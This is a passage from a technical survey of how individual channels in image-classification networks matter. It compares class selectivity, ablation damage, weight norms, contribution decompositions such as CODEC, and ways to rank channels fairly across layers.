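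The index does not show how many classes a channel responds to. Suppose a channel for beds averages 5 on bedrooms, 4 on each of four similar scenes and 0.1 on each of 360 other classes. The average over all classes except bedrooms is 0.14, so the selectivity is 0.94, even though the channel responds strongly to five classes. A channel that carries a little information about every class has low selectivity. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with mutual information, which can be high for a channel that carries information about several classes, and got similar results.

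Many earlier studies had focused on selective units. To test whether these units matter more than others, Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero and compared its selectivity with the resulting change in test loss. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a small, fully connected network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In the convolutional network, removing selective channels tended to do less damage, and early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others.

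They concluded that highly selective channels might even harm performance, and that explaining a network by studying such channels could be misleading. They cautioned that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not hold for channels that respond to a feature such as a texture.

Part of this result may follow from averaging over all images. A channel with a selectivity of 1 is active only on images of one class, so setting it to zero doesn't change the network's output on other images. Removing it can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the test set, which is 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.27 with 365 classes and 0.1 with 1,000. This limit doesn't apply to unselective channels. Few channels are perfectly selective, but the more a channel's activity is confined to one class, the fewer images its removal can affect.

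### The same removals, class by class

Zhou and colleagues also removed single channels, from AlexNet and ResNet-18, but recorded accuracy separately for each class. They trained the networks on ImageNet and on Places, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

Removing AlexNet's channel for beds, described earlier, lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points but overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. The validation set has 200 images for each of 365 classes, or 73,000 in total. A 23-point drop in one class is a net loss of 46 correct answers, which lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points.

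Removing other channels did more damage to single classes. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, more than half of the channels, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Yet no single removal in the three layers examined lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. A few classes improved slightly after a removal, but they had no recognisable connection with what the channel responded to.

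Selectivity becomes a useful predictor when damage is measured on single classes. Ablating more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the class that suffered most. The two studies therefore agree about the networks but define importance differently, a distinction that *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* also draws. The L1 norm of a channel's filter, in contrast, predicted both kinds of damage.

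Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class each removal would damage most. They trained a simple classifier on channels from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on channels from two others. It was right for 38.1% of channels when it used their selectivity for each class, and for 38.7% when it used their match with labelled visual concepts such as "bed". Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time. Zhou and colleagues rank concepts above selectivity on this evidence, but AlexNet's last convolutional layer normally has 256 channels, so the difference is about three channels out of 512. Selectivity gives a clue to a channel's role, but the predictions were usually wrong, so finding which classes depend on a channel still requires removing it.

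The largest of 365 class drops has a statistical weakness. Each class has only 200 images, so chance alone moves some classes down after almost any disturbance, and picking the largest drop selects for this. Zhou and colleagues' control, which applies a random rotation to the layer, has the same bias and so allows a fair comparison. A rotation mixes the channels into an equal number of new directions without losing information. If $a$ is the list of channel activations at one position and $q$ is a direction of length 1, removing that direction gives

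$$a' = a - (q\cdot a)\,q$$

If $q$ points along a single channel, this is ordinary zero ablation. For a full set of perpendicular directions, the values $(q \cdot a)^2$ add up to the same total as the squared channel activations, so the average squared disturbance is the same in both conditions.

In AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a channel reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, though the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. Removing a random direction can make some activations negative, which a ReLU never outputs, so the control is probably harsher than the real removal. The concentration of class damage in individual channels is therefore a property of the trained network, not a result of removing any direction of similar size.

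Several channels together can account for most of a class's accuracy. In the greedy search described earlier, the average drop in a class's accuracy grew from about 28 points after five removals to more than 40 after ten. For some classes, accuracy fell very low after 10 to 15 removals. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar result in an audio model. Switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected recognition of musical genres, while switching off random neurons had no effect.

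How much a class depends on one channel also varies with the training method. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout that switched off a random half of the channels in its last convolutional layer in each training batch. Accuracy was 2% lower, and the maximum class drop became much smaller for all the channels in that layer. Dropout favours spreading information about each class over many channels, because any one of them may be switched off during training. With dropout, fewer channels matched a recognisable concept, and class damage increased in the layer before. Batch normalisation also reduced the maximum class drops in every layer, at similar overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues likewise found lower selectivity in networks with batch normalisation. The 50-point loss for waterfalls was measured in a network without batch normalisation, so it is a poor guide to how much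 a class depends on one channel in a more recent design.

### Whether a network has to learn selective channels

Ablation measures how much a trained network relies on a channel, but it cannot show whether the network could have learned the task without such channels, because every other weight was trained with that channel present. It can also miss selectivity that matters if selective channels can substitute for one another.

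Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing what the network learns. They added a term to the loss that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the channels, taken first within each layer and then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They trained 20 copies of the network for each setting. Tiny ImageNet, used for one of the networks below, is a reduced version of ImageNet.

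| Network and task | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 20 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 10 | About −1 point |

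The networks did not need most of their selectivity to classify accurately. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at $\alpha = 5$ ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single channels into combinations of channels. Suppose one channel averages 4 on bedrooms and 0 on living rooms, and a second does the reverse. With only these two classes, both have a selectivity of 1. If the averages become 3 and 2 for the first channel and 2 and 3 for the second, each has a selectivity of only 0.2, but the next layer can still tell the classes apart by subtracting one channel from the other. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combination of channels with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than redistribute selectivity. In the last two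 convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed nearly the same, so strongly class-selective combinations remained there even when single channels were less selective.

These results do not contradict the damage that Zhou and colleagues measured, because a network trained under the penalty has different channels from one trained without it. The penalized network's accuracy shows that the task can be solved another way, but the ordinary AlexNet still loses 23 points on youth hostels without its bed channel. The relevant evidence for explaining an existing network's decision comes from that network.

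In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet and found that a network may need selectivity while it learns, even if it can do without it afterwards. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epochs and then fell, except in the last group of layers. Networks trained with a penalty on selectivity from the start ended with significantly lower accuracy, but those penalised only from epoch 5 onwards did about as well as networks trained without the penalty. In the finished network, removing selective channels did less damage than removing random ones, again except in the last group of layers. The researchers suggest that selective channels in earlier layers are left over from shortcuts that helped the network early in training.

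*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposes a more demanding removal test. If a network relies on single channels for a feature such as curves, removing a channel should lower accuracy on images with curves in proportion to how selective the channel is for them. If the network relies more on curve information spread over many channels, removing the combination that best represents curves should do more damage than removing any single channel. The rotation control comes close to this comparison, but it uses random combinations of channels. It shows that single channels matter more than random combinations, but it doesn't test whether a well-chosen combination would matter more than a single channel.

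### Removing a class's channels or keeping only those

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested whether a class's top channels are sufficient as well as necessary. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they set each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer to zero, one at a time, and ranked the channels by the drop in that class's accuracy. They used training images for the ranking and validation images to measure the damage from removing whole sets of channels. Using separate images avoids the selection bias of the greedy search.

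For ski resorts, the top four channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The middle column below gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes. The test weights ski resorts and other scenes equally, so guessing scores 50%.

| Channels removed | Ski resort against the rest | Choice among all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | |
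| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across classes, removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, which is close to chance, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

The two-way measure makes the damage from removal look smaller than it would as a drop in ordinary class accuracy, because it averages accuracy on ski resorts with accuracy on other scenes. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, the second figure is nearly 100%, so a score of 81.4% means that the network recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and a score of 53.5% means that it recognises only about 7%. Removing 20 channels would then lower ordinary class accuracy by about 56 points, twice the 28 points in the table.

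In the test of sufficiency, the same measure can be high even when a network mislabels many other scenes. A network that recognised 90% of ski resorts but also labelled 35% of all other scenes "ski resort" would score about 77.5%, nearly the same as the network with 20 channels. The 20-channel network may well make many such mistakes, since it gets only 2.1% of answers right in the full task. Its channels are sufficient to separate ski resorts from other scenes most of the time, but this does not establish that they can pick "ski resort" out of 365 possible answers without false alarms.

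The last column also shows that the 20 channels help classify other scenes. Losing 56 points on one class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.15 points, but overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so most of the lost correct answers must have been in other classes. Bau and colleagues found that channels important to many classes also matched recognisable concepts best. A snow or tree detector fits this description, because it can help identify many kinds of outdoor scene.

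In *CHIP*, Cui, Wang and Wang (2019) examined this sharing by ranking VGG16's channels separately for each ImageNet class. They switched off random sets of channels in one layer, with 100 sets per training image and about a hundred million in total. For each class, they then fitted a weighted sum that predicts the class's probability from the average activations of the remaining channels. In the last convolutional layer, two species of frog shared several of their top channels, while tree frogs and zebras shared hardly any.

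Only a few channels mattered for each class in these rankings, but the method encourages that result with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The fit uses differences between images as well as the effects of switching channels off, so a channel that is merely active on pictures of frogs could receive some weight without raising the probability of "frog". The overlap between similar classes is plausible, but removing the shared channels and measuring accuracy on both frog classes would test it more directly.

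### Groups of channels that contribute together

Ranking channels one at a time does not show which of them work together. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (March 2026) introduces CODEC, a method that looks for groups in the channels' contributions. It starts from the integrated-gradients scores described earlier, which measure each ResNet-50 channel's contribution to the highest logit on each image, and keeps only the positive scores.

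A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe each image's list of contributions, $c$, as a sum of recurring patterns:

$$\hat{c} = D z$$

Each column of the matrix $D$ is a pattern, which the paper calls a mode, that assigns every channel a weight of zero or more. The list $z$ holds the loadings, which are the strengths of the modes on that image. Any loading below a threshold becomes zero, so only some modes describe a given image. Training adjusts the modes to minimize the squared difference between $c$ and $\hat{c}$. In the four-channel example, channels 2 and 3 each add 2 to the cat logit. A mode with weight 1 on both channels and a loading of 2 would reproduce both contributions.

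The standard setting allows three times as many modes as the layer has channels. On average over layers, the modes account for 85% of the variation in contributions. The researchers train the autoencoder without class labels, then find the modes whose loadings best match each class. These modes tend to follow the class more closely than single channels do. Modes can also correspond to parts that several classes share. For example, two modes associated with violins also picked out features such as shiny wood and hands in photographs of other classes.

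To test the groups, the researchers removed the channels with the most weight in a class's mode, or removed all the others. For the "black widow" spider class, they removed 2% of channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes. This greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, eliminating a class took fewer channels when the groups were based on contributions than when the same procedure was applied to activations. This is good evidence that contributions are better than activations for identifying the channels a class depends on.

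The method also worked for dogs, a category without a label of its own. The researchers added together all the modes that correlated with pictures of dogs. Removing the channels in this combined group from late layers left the network unable to classify dogs, with little effect on other classes. Keeping only those channels preserved accuracy on dogs but reduced it to almost zero on everything else.

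The specificity test is easier to pass than it may appear, because it compares each target class with a randomly chosen one. ImageNet has only five spider classes besides the black widow, so a random class will almost never be one of them. If similar classes share channels, as Cui and colleagues found for frogs, removing the black widow channels might also harm recognition of tarantulas, and the comparison would rarely detect it. The researchers also computed the contributions, matched modes to classes and measured accuracy on the same validation images. Using separate training and validation images, as Bau and colleagues did, would give a cleaner estimate of the damage.

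CODEC's groups also leave out the channels that count against a class, and a channel that contributes to the highest logit may raise the logits of rival classes by the same amount. The researchers also tried replacing the highest logit with the difference between the top two logits. Contributions were about equally sparse for both targets, with a similarly small share of channels supplying most of the total. The channels could still differ between the two targets, as in the sports car example.

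### Rankings for a single image

Class rankings can carry over to individual images. Bau and colleagues took a photograph that the network correctly labelled "ski resort" and altered it, too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network label it "bedroom". The changes weakened the responses of channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those of channels for beds, people's heads and sofas. Across 1,000 such attacks, the channels whose peak activations changed most were those ranked most important to the original and new classes in the removal tests. The attacks removed no channels, so they provide a different kind of evidence for the class rankings.

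But a class ranking can also fail on every image of the class. Suppose half the ski resort photographs show open slopes and half show villages. The table shows how much each of three channels adds to the margin of "ski resort" over its strongest rival, which is the same class for every image. All other channels together subtract 4.

| Photograph | Snow channel | House channel | Sky channel | Margin |
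|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open slope | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Village | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

The sky channel ranks first on average but second on each photograph. Removing it lowers the margins on both open slopes and villages to 1, and the network still classifies every photograph as "ski resort". Removing the snow channel lowers the margin on open slopes to −1, which changes their classification, but doesn't affect the villages. Removing the house channel changes the classification of the villages but doesn't affect the open slopes. Removing either the snow or the house channel therefore lowers the class's accuracy by 50 points, while removing the sky channel doesn't lower it, even though that channel has the highest average contribution.

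The rankings for the two photographs are exact opposites, with a rank correlation of −1, but the averages do not show this. Accuracy on the class is more informative because it identifies snow and houses as the channels that matter, but it does not show that they matter on different photographs. A researcher can find that out by keeping the result for each image and comparing which answers change when each channel is removed.

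Grouping images by their contributions can also preserve such differences. CODEC gives every image its own loadings, so open slopes and villages could appear as two modes of one class. The best-matching mode for pandas had a correlation of 0.6 with the average contributions on panda photographs, so it only partly matched the class average. To explain how the network classified a particular photograph, a researcher would need that photograph's own contributions or loadings, and would then have to remove the top channels and check whether the network's answer for that photograph changes.

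## Comparing the most and least important channels across layers

The damage from removing a channel has the same units in every layer, so researchers can compare it across layers. Weight norms, activations, gradient scores and class selectivity all depend partly on the layer, so ranking a whole network by one of them can fill the top or bottom of the list with channels from a single layer. A score that predicts damage perfectly within every layer can even correlate negatively with damage across the whole network.

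### Why raw scores differ between layers

Layers differ in width. ResNet-50 has 64 channels in its first layer and 2,048 in its last, so ten channels make up 16% of the first layer and 0.5% of the last. Layers also differ in the scale of their activations, which is partly arbitrary because the next layer's weights can compensate for any change in scale.

Resolution affects any score that sums or averages over a grid. In VGG-16, a channel has 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions in the first layer and 14 × 14 = 196 in the last convolutional layer. The gradient score that Molchanov and colleagues introduced in 2016 divides by the number of positions. So if two channels in these layers have the same total effect on the loss, the one in the first layer gets a score 256 times smaller.

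Max pooling also prevents many values in an early grid from reaching the next layer. It shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block, which discards three of every four values when the blocks are 2×2. Liao, Gao and Zhang (2024) argue in *Neuron Abandoning Attention Flow* that heatmaps of intermediate layers are misleading because they include such values. This objection applies to mean activation and to Grad-CAM, which gives a whole channel one weight, but not to gradient times activation calculated position by position, because the gradient at a discarded position is zero.

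Finally, layers differ in their distance from the output. Removing a channel from the last convolutional layer removes only that channel's contribution to the logits, while removing one from the first layer can change thousands of later channels. Some of the damage from removing an early channel therefore comes from changes to the later channels.

### Putting layers on a common scale

Suppose layer A has three channels whose removal lowers accuracy by 10, 9 and 8 points, and layer B has three whose removal lowers it by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows how three common adjustments change these numbers. The fourth column divides each value by the square root of the sum of the squared values in its layer, as Molchanov and colleagues do. The last column rescales the values in each layer so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

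| Channel | Damage (points) | Rank within layer | Divided by layer norm | Rescaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| A2 | 9 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| A3 | 8 | 3 | 0.51 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| B3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.27 | 0 |

All three adjustments hide that every channel in A matters far more than any channel in B. Dividing by the layer norm even ranks B1 first overall, although removing it does only 0.3 points of damage. Damage should therefore stay in its original units. Adjustment makes sense for a score whose scale differs between layers for reasons unrelated to importance.

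Molchanov and colleagues' gradient score is one of these. Across all layers together, they compared several scores with the measured change in loss, before and after dividing each score by its layer's norm. The table gives the rank correlations, with the raw score's value first in each pair.

| Network and task | Weight norm | Mean activation | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.64 | 0.14 / 0.73 |
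| VGG-16, flowers | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.02 / 0.70 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.78 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.28 / 0.13 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.37 / 0.75 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.67 / 0.44 | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.55 |

The raw gradient score was almost useless for comparing channels across the layers of VGG-16, but normalising it fixed the problem. Other adjustments worked nearly as well on the bird data. Dividing by the sum of the scores in each layer gave 0.71, and rescaling the scores from 0 to 1 gave 0.67.

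Normalisation lowered the correlation for the weight norm in all five cases, probably because the differences between layers partly matched real differences in importance. In the VGG-16 trained on birds, raw weight norms tended to be higher in the first layers, and the measured importance of channels also tended to fall with depth. Dividing by the layer norm removes that agreement.

The division also tends to give higher scores to channels in narrow layers. If all the channels in a layer have equal scores, each gets 1/√64 = 0.125 in a layer of 64 channels and 1/√512 = 0.044 in a layer of 512. VGG-16's layers get wider with depth, so the division alone makes channels in later layers look less important on average.

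Molchanov and colleagues ranked all 4,224 channels of VGG-16 by how much damage removing each one caused. The median channel was less important in later layers, and layers followed by max pooling tended to rank higher than the others. But every layer had some channels near the top of the list and some near the bottom, a spread that comparing only the layers' averages would miss.

### Equal numbers or equal fractions

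An experimenter who removes the top and bottom channels of each layer also has to decide whether to remove the same number from each layer, which compares typical channels, or the same fraction, which compares whole layers. Suppose removing one channel lowers accuracy by 1 point in a narrow layer of 10 channels and by 0.1 points in a wide layer of 100, and that these losses add up. Removing five channels then lowers accuracy by 5 points in the narrow layer and 0.5 points in the wide one, while removing half the channels lowers it by 5 points in either layer.

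Ranking channels by importance alone is not quite right for saving computation, because some channels require much more computation than others. One channel in VGG-16's second layer takes about 58 million arithmetic operations per image, while one in its last convolutional layers takes 1.8 million. Molchanov and colleagues therefore offer a version of their score that subtracts a penalty proportional to the computation each channel requires, which moves the most demanding channels towards the bottom of the ranking. The user sets the size of the penalty.

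A fair comparison of top and bottom channels also needs random removals from the same layer. Suppose removing the top tenth of channels in an early layer lowers accuracy by 20 points, a random tenth by 10 and the bottom tenth by 5. In a late layer, the figures are 6, 1 and 0. The gap between top and bottom is wider in the early layer, at 15 points against 6. But removing the top channels does twice as much damage as removing random ones in the early layer, and six times as much in the late layer. Reporting all three figures for each layer shows both that the early layer is more fragile and that the ranking separates channels more sharply in the late one.

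### How pooling layers can reverse a correlation

Class selectivity is a ratio, so doubling a channel's activations does not change it. It still can't be compared freely between layers, because channels in later layers tend to be more selective. The following table lists three channels from an early layer and three from a late one.

| Layer | Selectivity | Damage | Selectivity rank (lowest first) | Damage rank (lowest first) |
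|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Early | 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Early | 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Late | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Late | 0.7 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Late | 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Within each layer, the more selective channel always does more damage, so the rank correlation is +1. Over all six channels, every pair of ranks differs by 3. The squared differences add up to 54, and the correlation is

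$$S = 1 - \frac{6 \times 54}{6^3 - 6} = -0.54$$

Anyone who saw only the pooled correlation would conclude that selective channels matter less. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because channels in the late layer are, on average, more selective but cause less damage when ablated, and this difference between layers outweighs the pattern within them. Calculating the correlation separately in each layer avoids the problem.

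Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a reversal of this kind in fully connected networks. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), and networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10. They averaged results over 50 networks per setting for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and over 35 for CIFAR-10.

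They reduced each unit's output to on or off and scored it in several ways. Mutual information measures how much the unit's state reveals about the class on average. A second score, Kullback–Leibler selectivity, uses only the class that stands out most:

$$\max_y \sum_t P(t \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(t \mid y)}{P(t)}$$

where $t$ is the unit's state and $y$ the class. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for exactly one class has a mutual information of 0.47 bits and a selectivity of 3.32. A unit that is on for exactly five classes scores 1 on both. The two measures therefore rank these units in opposite orders.

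Amjad and colleagues then set more and more units to zero, in order of their scores. When they ranked both layers of the MNIST networks together by mutual information, removing the lowest-scoring units first did more damage than removing units at random. If the score measured importance, it should have done less. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in those trained with dropout.

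In the dropout networks, most first-layer units had lower mutual information with the class than any second-layer unit, so removing units from lowest to highest eliminated almost the whole first layer before any of the second. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of removed units approached 100, the size of the first layer. The first-layer units detect general features that the second layer needs, even though each alone carries little information about the class.

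When the researchers ranked each layer separately, the relation generally became positive for networks with ReLUs. Removing units with high mutual information did more damage than removing random ones, and removing units with low mutual information did less. Exceptions included the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, where removing the least selective units did more damage than removing random ones. The results were less clear for networks with batch normalisation, or with sigmoids in place of ReLUs.

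### Selectivity and damage at different depths

Amjad and colleagues present their finding as a way to reconcile their results with the correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage that Morcos and colleagues reported in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The conditions for a reversal were present, since selectivity rose with depth in that network and in ResNet-50, and removing early channels did more damage than removing later ones.

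But pooling the layers cannot be the whole explanation. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each layer, early layers accounted for most of the negative relation and later layers showed none. Selective channels in the early layers of these networks therefore tended to matter less than other channels in the same layer. In a pure case of Simpson's paradox, the correlation within layers would have been positive.

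Differences between the studies could explain this. Morcos and colleagues removed single channels from convolutional networks, usually with batch normalisation, while Amjad and colleagues removed growing sets of units from fully connected networks. When Amjad and colleagues used batch normalisation, they found only a weak relation. They left convolutional networks to future work, so the positive correlations they found within layers may not hold for channels.

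### Dead channels

A dead channel outputs zero at every position of every image in the dataset. Replacing it with zero or with its mean changes nothing, so its damage is exactly zero. Morcos and colleagues assign such channels a selectivity of zero.

Dead channels can create a positive correlation between selectivity and damage even when the active channels show none or a negative one. Suppose three active channels have selectivities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and damage of 3, 2 and 1. Their rank correlation is −1. Adding three dead channels, with zeros for both values, raises it to +0.74 if tied channels share their average rank. This positive correlation mostly reflects the difference between dead and active channels.

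Inactive units probably contributed to the positive results of Amjad and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Only about 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing all the others had a negligible effect. Any score that separates active units from inactive ones would pass that test, even if it ranked the 70 active units at random.

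Ranking channels by weight norm can lead to the opposite error. A filter with large weights ranks high, but if batch normalisation adds a strongly negative shift, the ReLU may set its whole channel to zero. A researcher can avoid both errors by counting the dead channels in each layer, listing them separately and ranking only the rest. The count applies only to the images tested, since a channel that outputs only zeros on one dataset may be active on another.

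If 20% of a layer's channels are dead, the bottom tenth can consist entirely of dead channels. In that case, the gap between the top and bottom tenths measures only how much the top channels matter.

### Residual connections

In a ResNet, the channels after a residual addition are running totals. Suppose channel 17 has a value of 3.0 when it enters a block, and the block adds 0.2. Removing the channel from the block's output before the addition takes away 0.2, while removing it after the addition takes away 3.2. Channel 17 could therefore rank near the bottom of the layer inside the block and near the top of the layer after it.

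A list of top channels that mixes the two kinds of layer therefore tends to favour the running totals. It may also include the same total several times, because channel 17 after one block is mostly the same signal as channel 17 after the next. Ranking the two kinds of layer separately avoids the bias, and grouping channels with the same number in consecutive blocks reduces the repetition.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* shows that removing an entire attention layer or an entire MLP (a small fully connected network inside each block) from a vision transformer lowered performance by only about 10%. The residual connection still carried the information from earlier blocks. Removing even the most important channel of such a layer can therefore do little damage on its own. If that channel is compared with one after the residual addition,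 the difference reflects the positions of the two layers more than the channels themselves.

### Removing the same share of every layer

Meyes and colleagues removed equal fractions of each convolutional layer in a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. For each filter, they selected the filters in the same layer with the most similar weights and set the whole group, up to 25% of the layer, to zero. They then averaged the drop in accuracy over all the groups in a layer.

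With 10% of channels removed, accuracy fell much more for layers 33 and 46 than for any others. Layers are numbered by counting every operation in the network, and the numbers match the standard PyTorch version, in which layer 33 is the 11th of 16 convolutional layers and layer 46 is the 15th. With 25% removed, these two layers stood out less because the drop in accuracy had grown considerably for some earlier layers, particularly 7, 17 and 20. Removing either amount from layer 40 hardly affected accuracy.

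Layer 40 and the two sensitive layers all have 512 filters, so width cannot explain the contrast between them. Width may explain part of the difference from earlier layers, because removing 10% of the filters means removing about 51 from a layer of 512 but only about 6 from a layer of 64.

Damage also doesn't always fall with depth. Meyes and colleagues had expected the earliest layers to matter most, because they detect general features that many classes share. They suggest that other parts of the network duplicate those general features, but not the features in layers 33 and 46. They also didn't find the pattern that Molchanov and colleagues saw in VGG-16, where layers before max pooling mattered more. Layer 49, the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, comes just before max pooling but had a comparatively small effect.

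The ranking of the layers by importance also changed with the class. One ImageNet class lost much more accuracy than the others when Meyes and colleagues removed 10% of layer 7 or layer 20, and less when they removed 10% of layer 33. Some removals raised accuracy on particular classes, most often when the layer mattered little overall.

The experiment removes groups of similar filters, so it compares layers but not the most and least important channels within each layer. Similar filters may be able to substitute for one another, so removing them together could do more damage than removing the same number of random filters.

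### Sparser contributions in later layers

To compare the gap between top and bottom channels at different depths, a researcher can measure how unevenly a layer's contributions are distributed. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, the 2026 paper that introduced CODEC, does this for ResNet-50 with the Hoyer index. For $n$ channels with contributions $c_k$, it is

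$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \dfrac{\sum_k |c_k|}{\sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2}}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

The index is 0 if all contributions have the same size and 1 if only one channel contributes. In the four-channel example, the index is 0.06 for the contributions to the cat logit (2, 2, 2 and −1) and 0.28 for the contributions to the margin (0, 2, 2 and −1.5). The index adjusts for the number of channels, so contributions drawn from the same distribution would score about the same in a layer of 256 channels as in one of 2,048.

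Contributions were sparser than activations at every depth the researchers examined, and the contributions became sparser towards the end of the network. On a typical image, a small group of late channels therefore makes most of the contribution to the highest logit, and the gap between the top channels and the rest is wider than in early layers.

Averaging over images can hide this gap. Suppose a dataset has four equally common classes, and a late layer has one channel for each class. Each channel contributes 4 on images of its own class and 0 on all other images. The gap between the top channel and the rest is 4 on every image, but each channel averages 1 over the dataset, so the averages show no gap. An early layer in which one channel contributes 2 on every image and the other three contribute 0.5 has a smaller gap than the late layer on each image (1.5 versus 4) but a larger one on average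 (1.5 versus 0).

The researchers found signs that late layers use different channels for different classes. They averaged the contributions for each class and counted how many independent patterns it took to describe 95% of the variation between classes. The number rose with depth. Part of the rise may come from layer width, because a layer of 256 channels can have at most 256 such patterns. But describing the contributions also took more patterns than describing the activations in the same layers, and width cannot explain that difference.

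The meaning of a last-place rank also changes with depth, because a channel's positive and negative totals are closely correlated in early layers and less so in later ones. The researchers suggest that early channels work in both directions to cancel repetition, since neighbouring parts of an image contain similar edges and textures.

A low net contribution is therefore more ambiguous in an early layer. A channel that adds 5 at some positions and subtracts 5 at others ranks as low as a dead channel, and so does one that adds and subtracts only 0.1. Totaling the positive and negative contributions separately distinguishes these channels.

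The steady rise in sparsity in ResNet-50 may not hold for other designs. In the vision transformer, sparsity first fell and then rose, and in the MLP layers it dropped again at the end. The most active channels are also not always the most helpful. When the researchers removed the channels most prominent in a class's activation pattern after the residual addition in the deeper half of the transformer, performance fell more on other classes than on that class. Some of those channels may have been active on the class while counting against it.

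### What the lowest-ranked channels respond to

Most studies display only the top channels. An exception is *ChannelExplorer*, a 2025 visualisation tool by Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues, which sorts a layer's channels by how differently they respond to a few chosen classes. It scores each channel by measuring the distance between its responses to images of two classes and adding up these distances over all pairs of classes.

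They examined the channels at the bottom of this list for the last convolutional block of Inception-v3. These channels responded irregularly to images of every class, mostly in the wrong parts of the picture. One was always active in the bottom left corner and another along the border, whatever the image showed. A channel that responds the same way to every image carries no information about the class. But it shifts the logits by nearly constant amounts, so setting it to zero could still change some answers.

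The researchers also asked nine graduate students to find misleading channels, using 25 images from five classes. All the students chose channels from the bottom half of the list, and removing every chosen channel left the model's performance unchanged. This is weak evidence about the chosen channels, because Ghorbani and Zou had removed 20 random filters from the same type of network without changing its accuracy. The distances also grow with the strength of a channel's activations, so a channel with weak activations can rank low even if it separates the classes well.

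*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (April 2026) includes the random control. The method ranks channels by their association with the tail of one Birman cat. It reconstructs an image from each channel and scores the channel by the share of the reconstruction's energy that falls on the tail. The score is a proportion, so a weak channel can rank as high as a strong one.

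| Channels removed (70% of the total) | Probability of "Birman" |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.83 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.88 |

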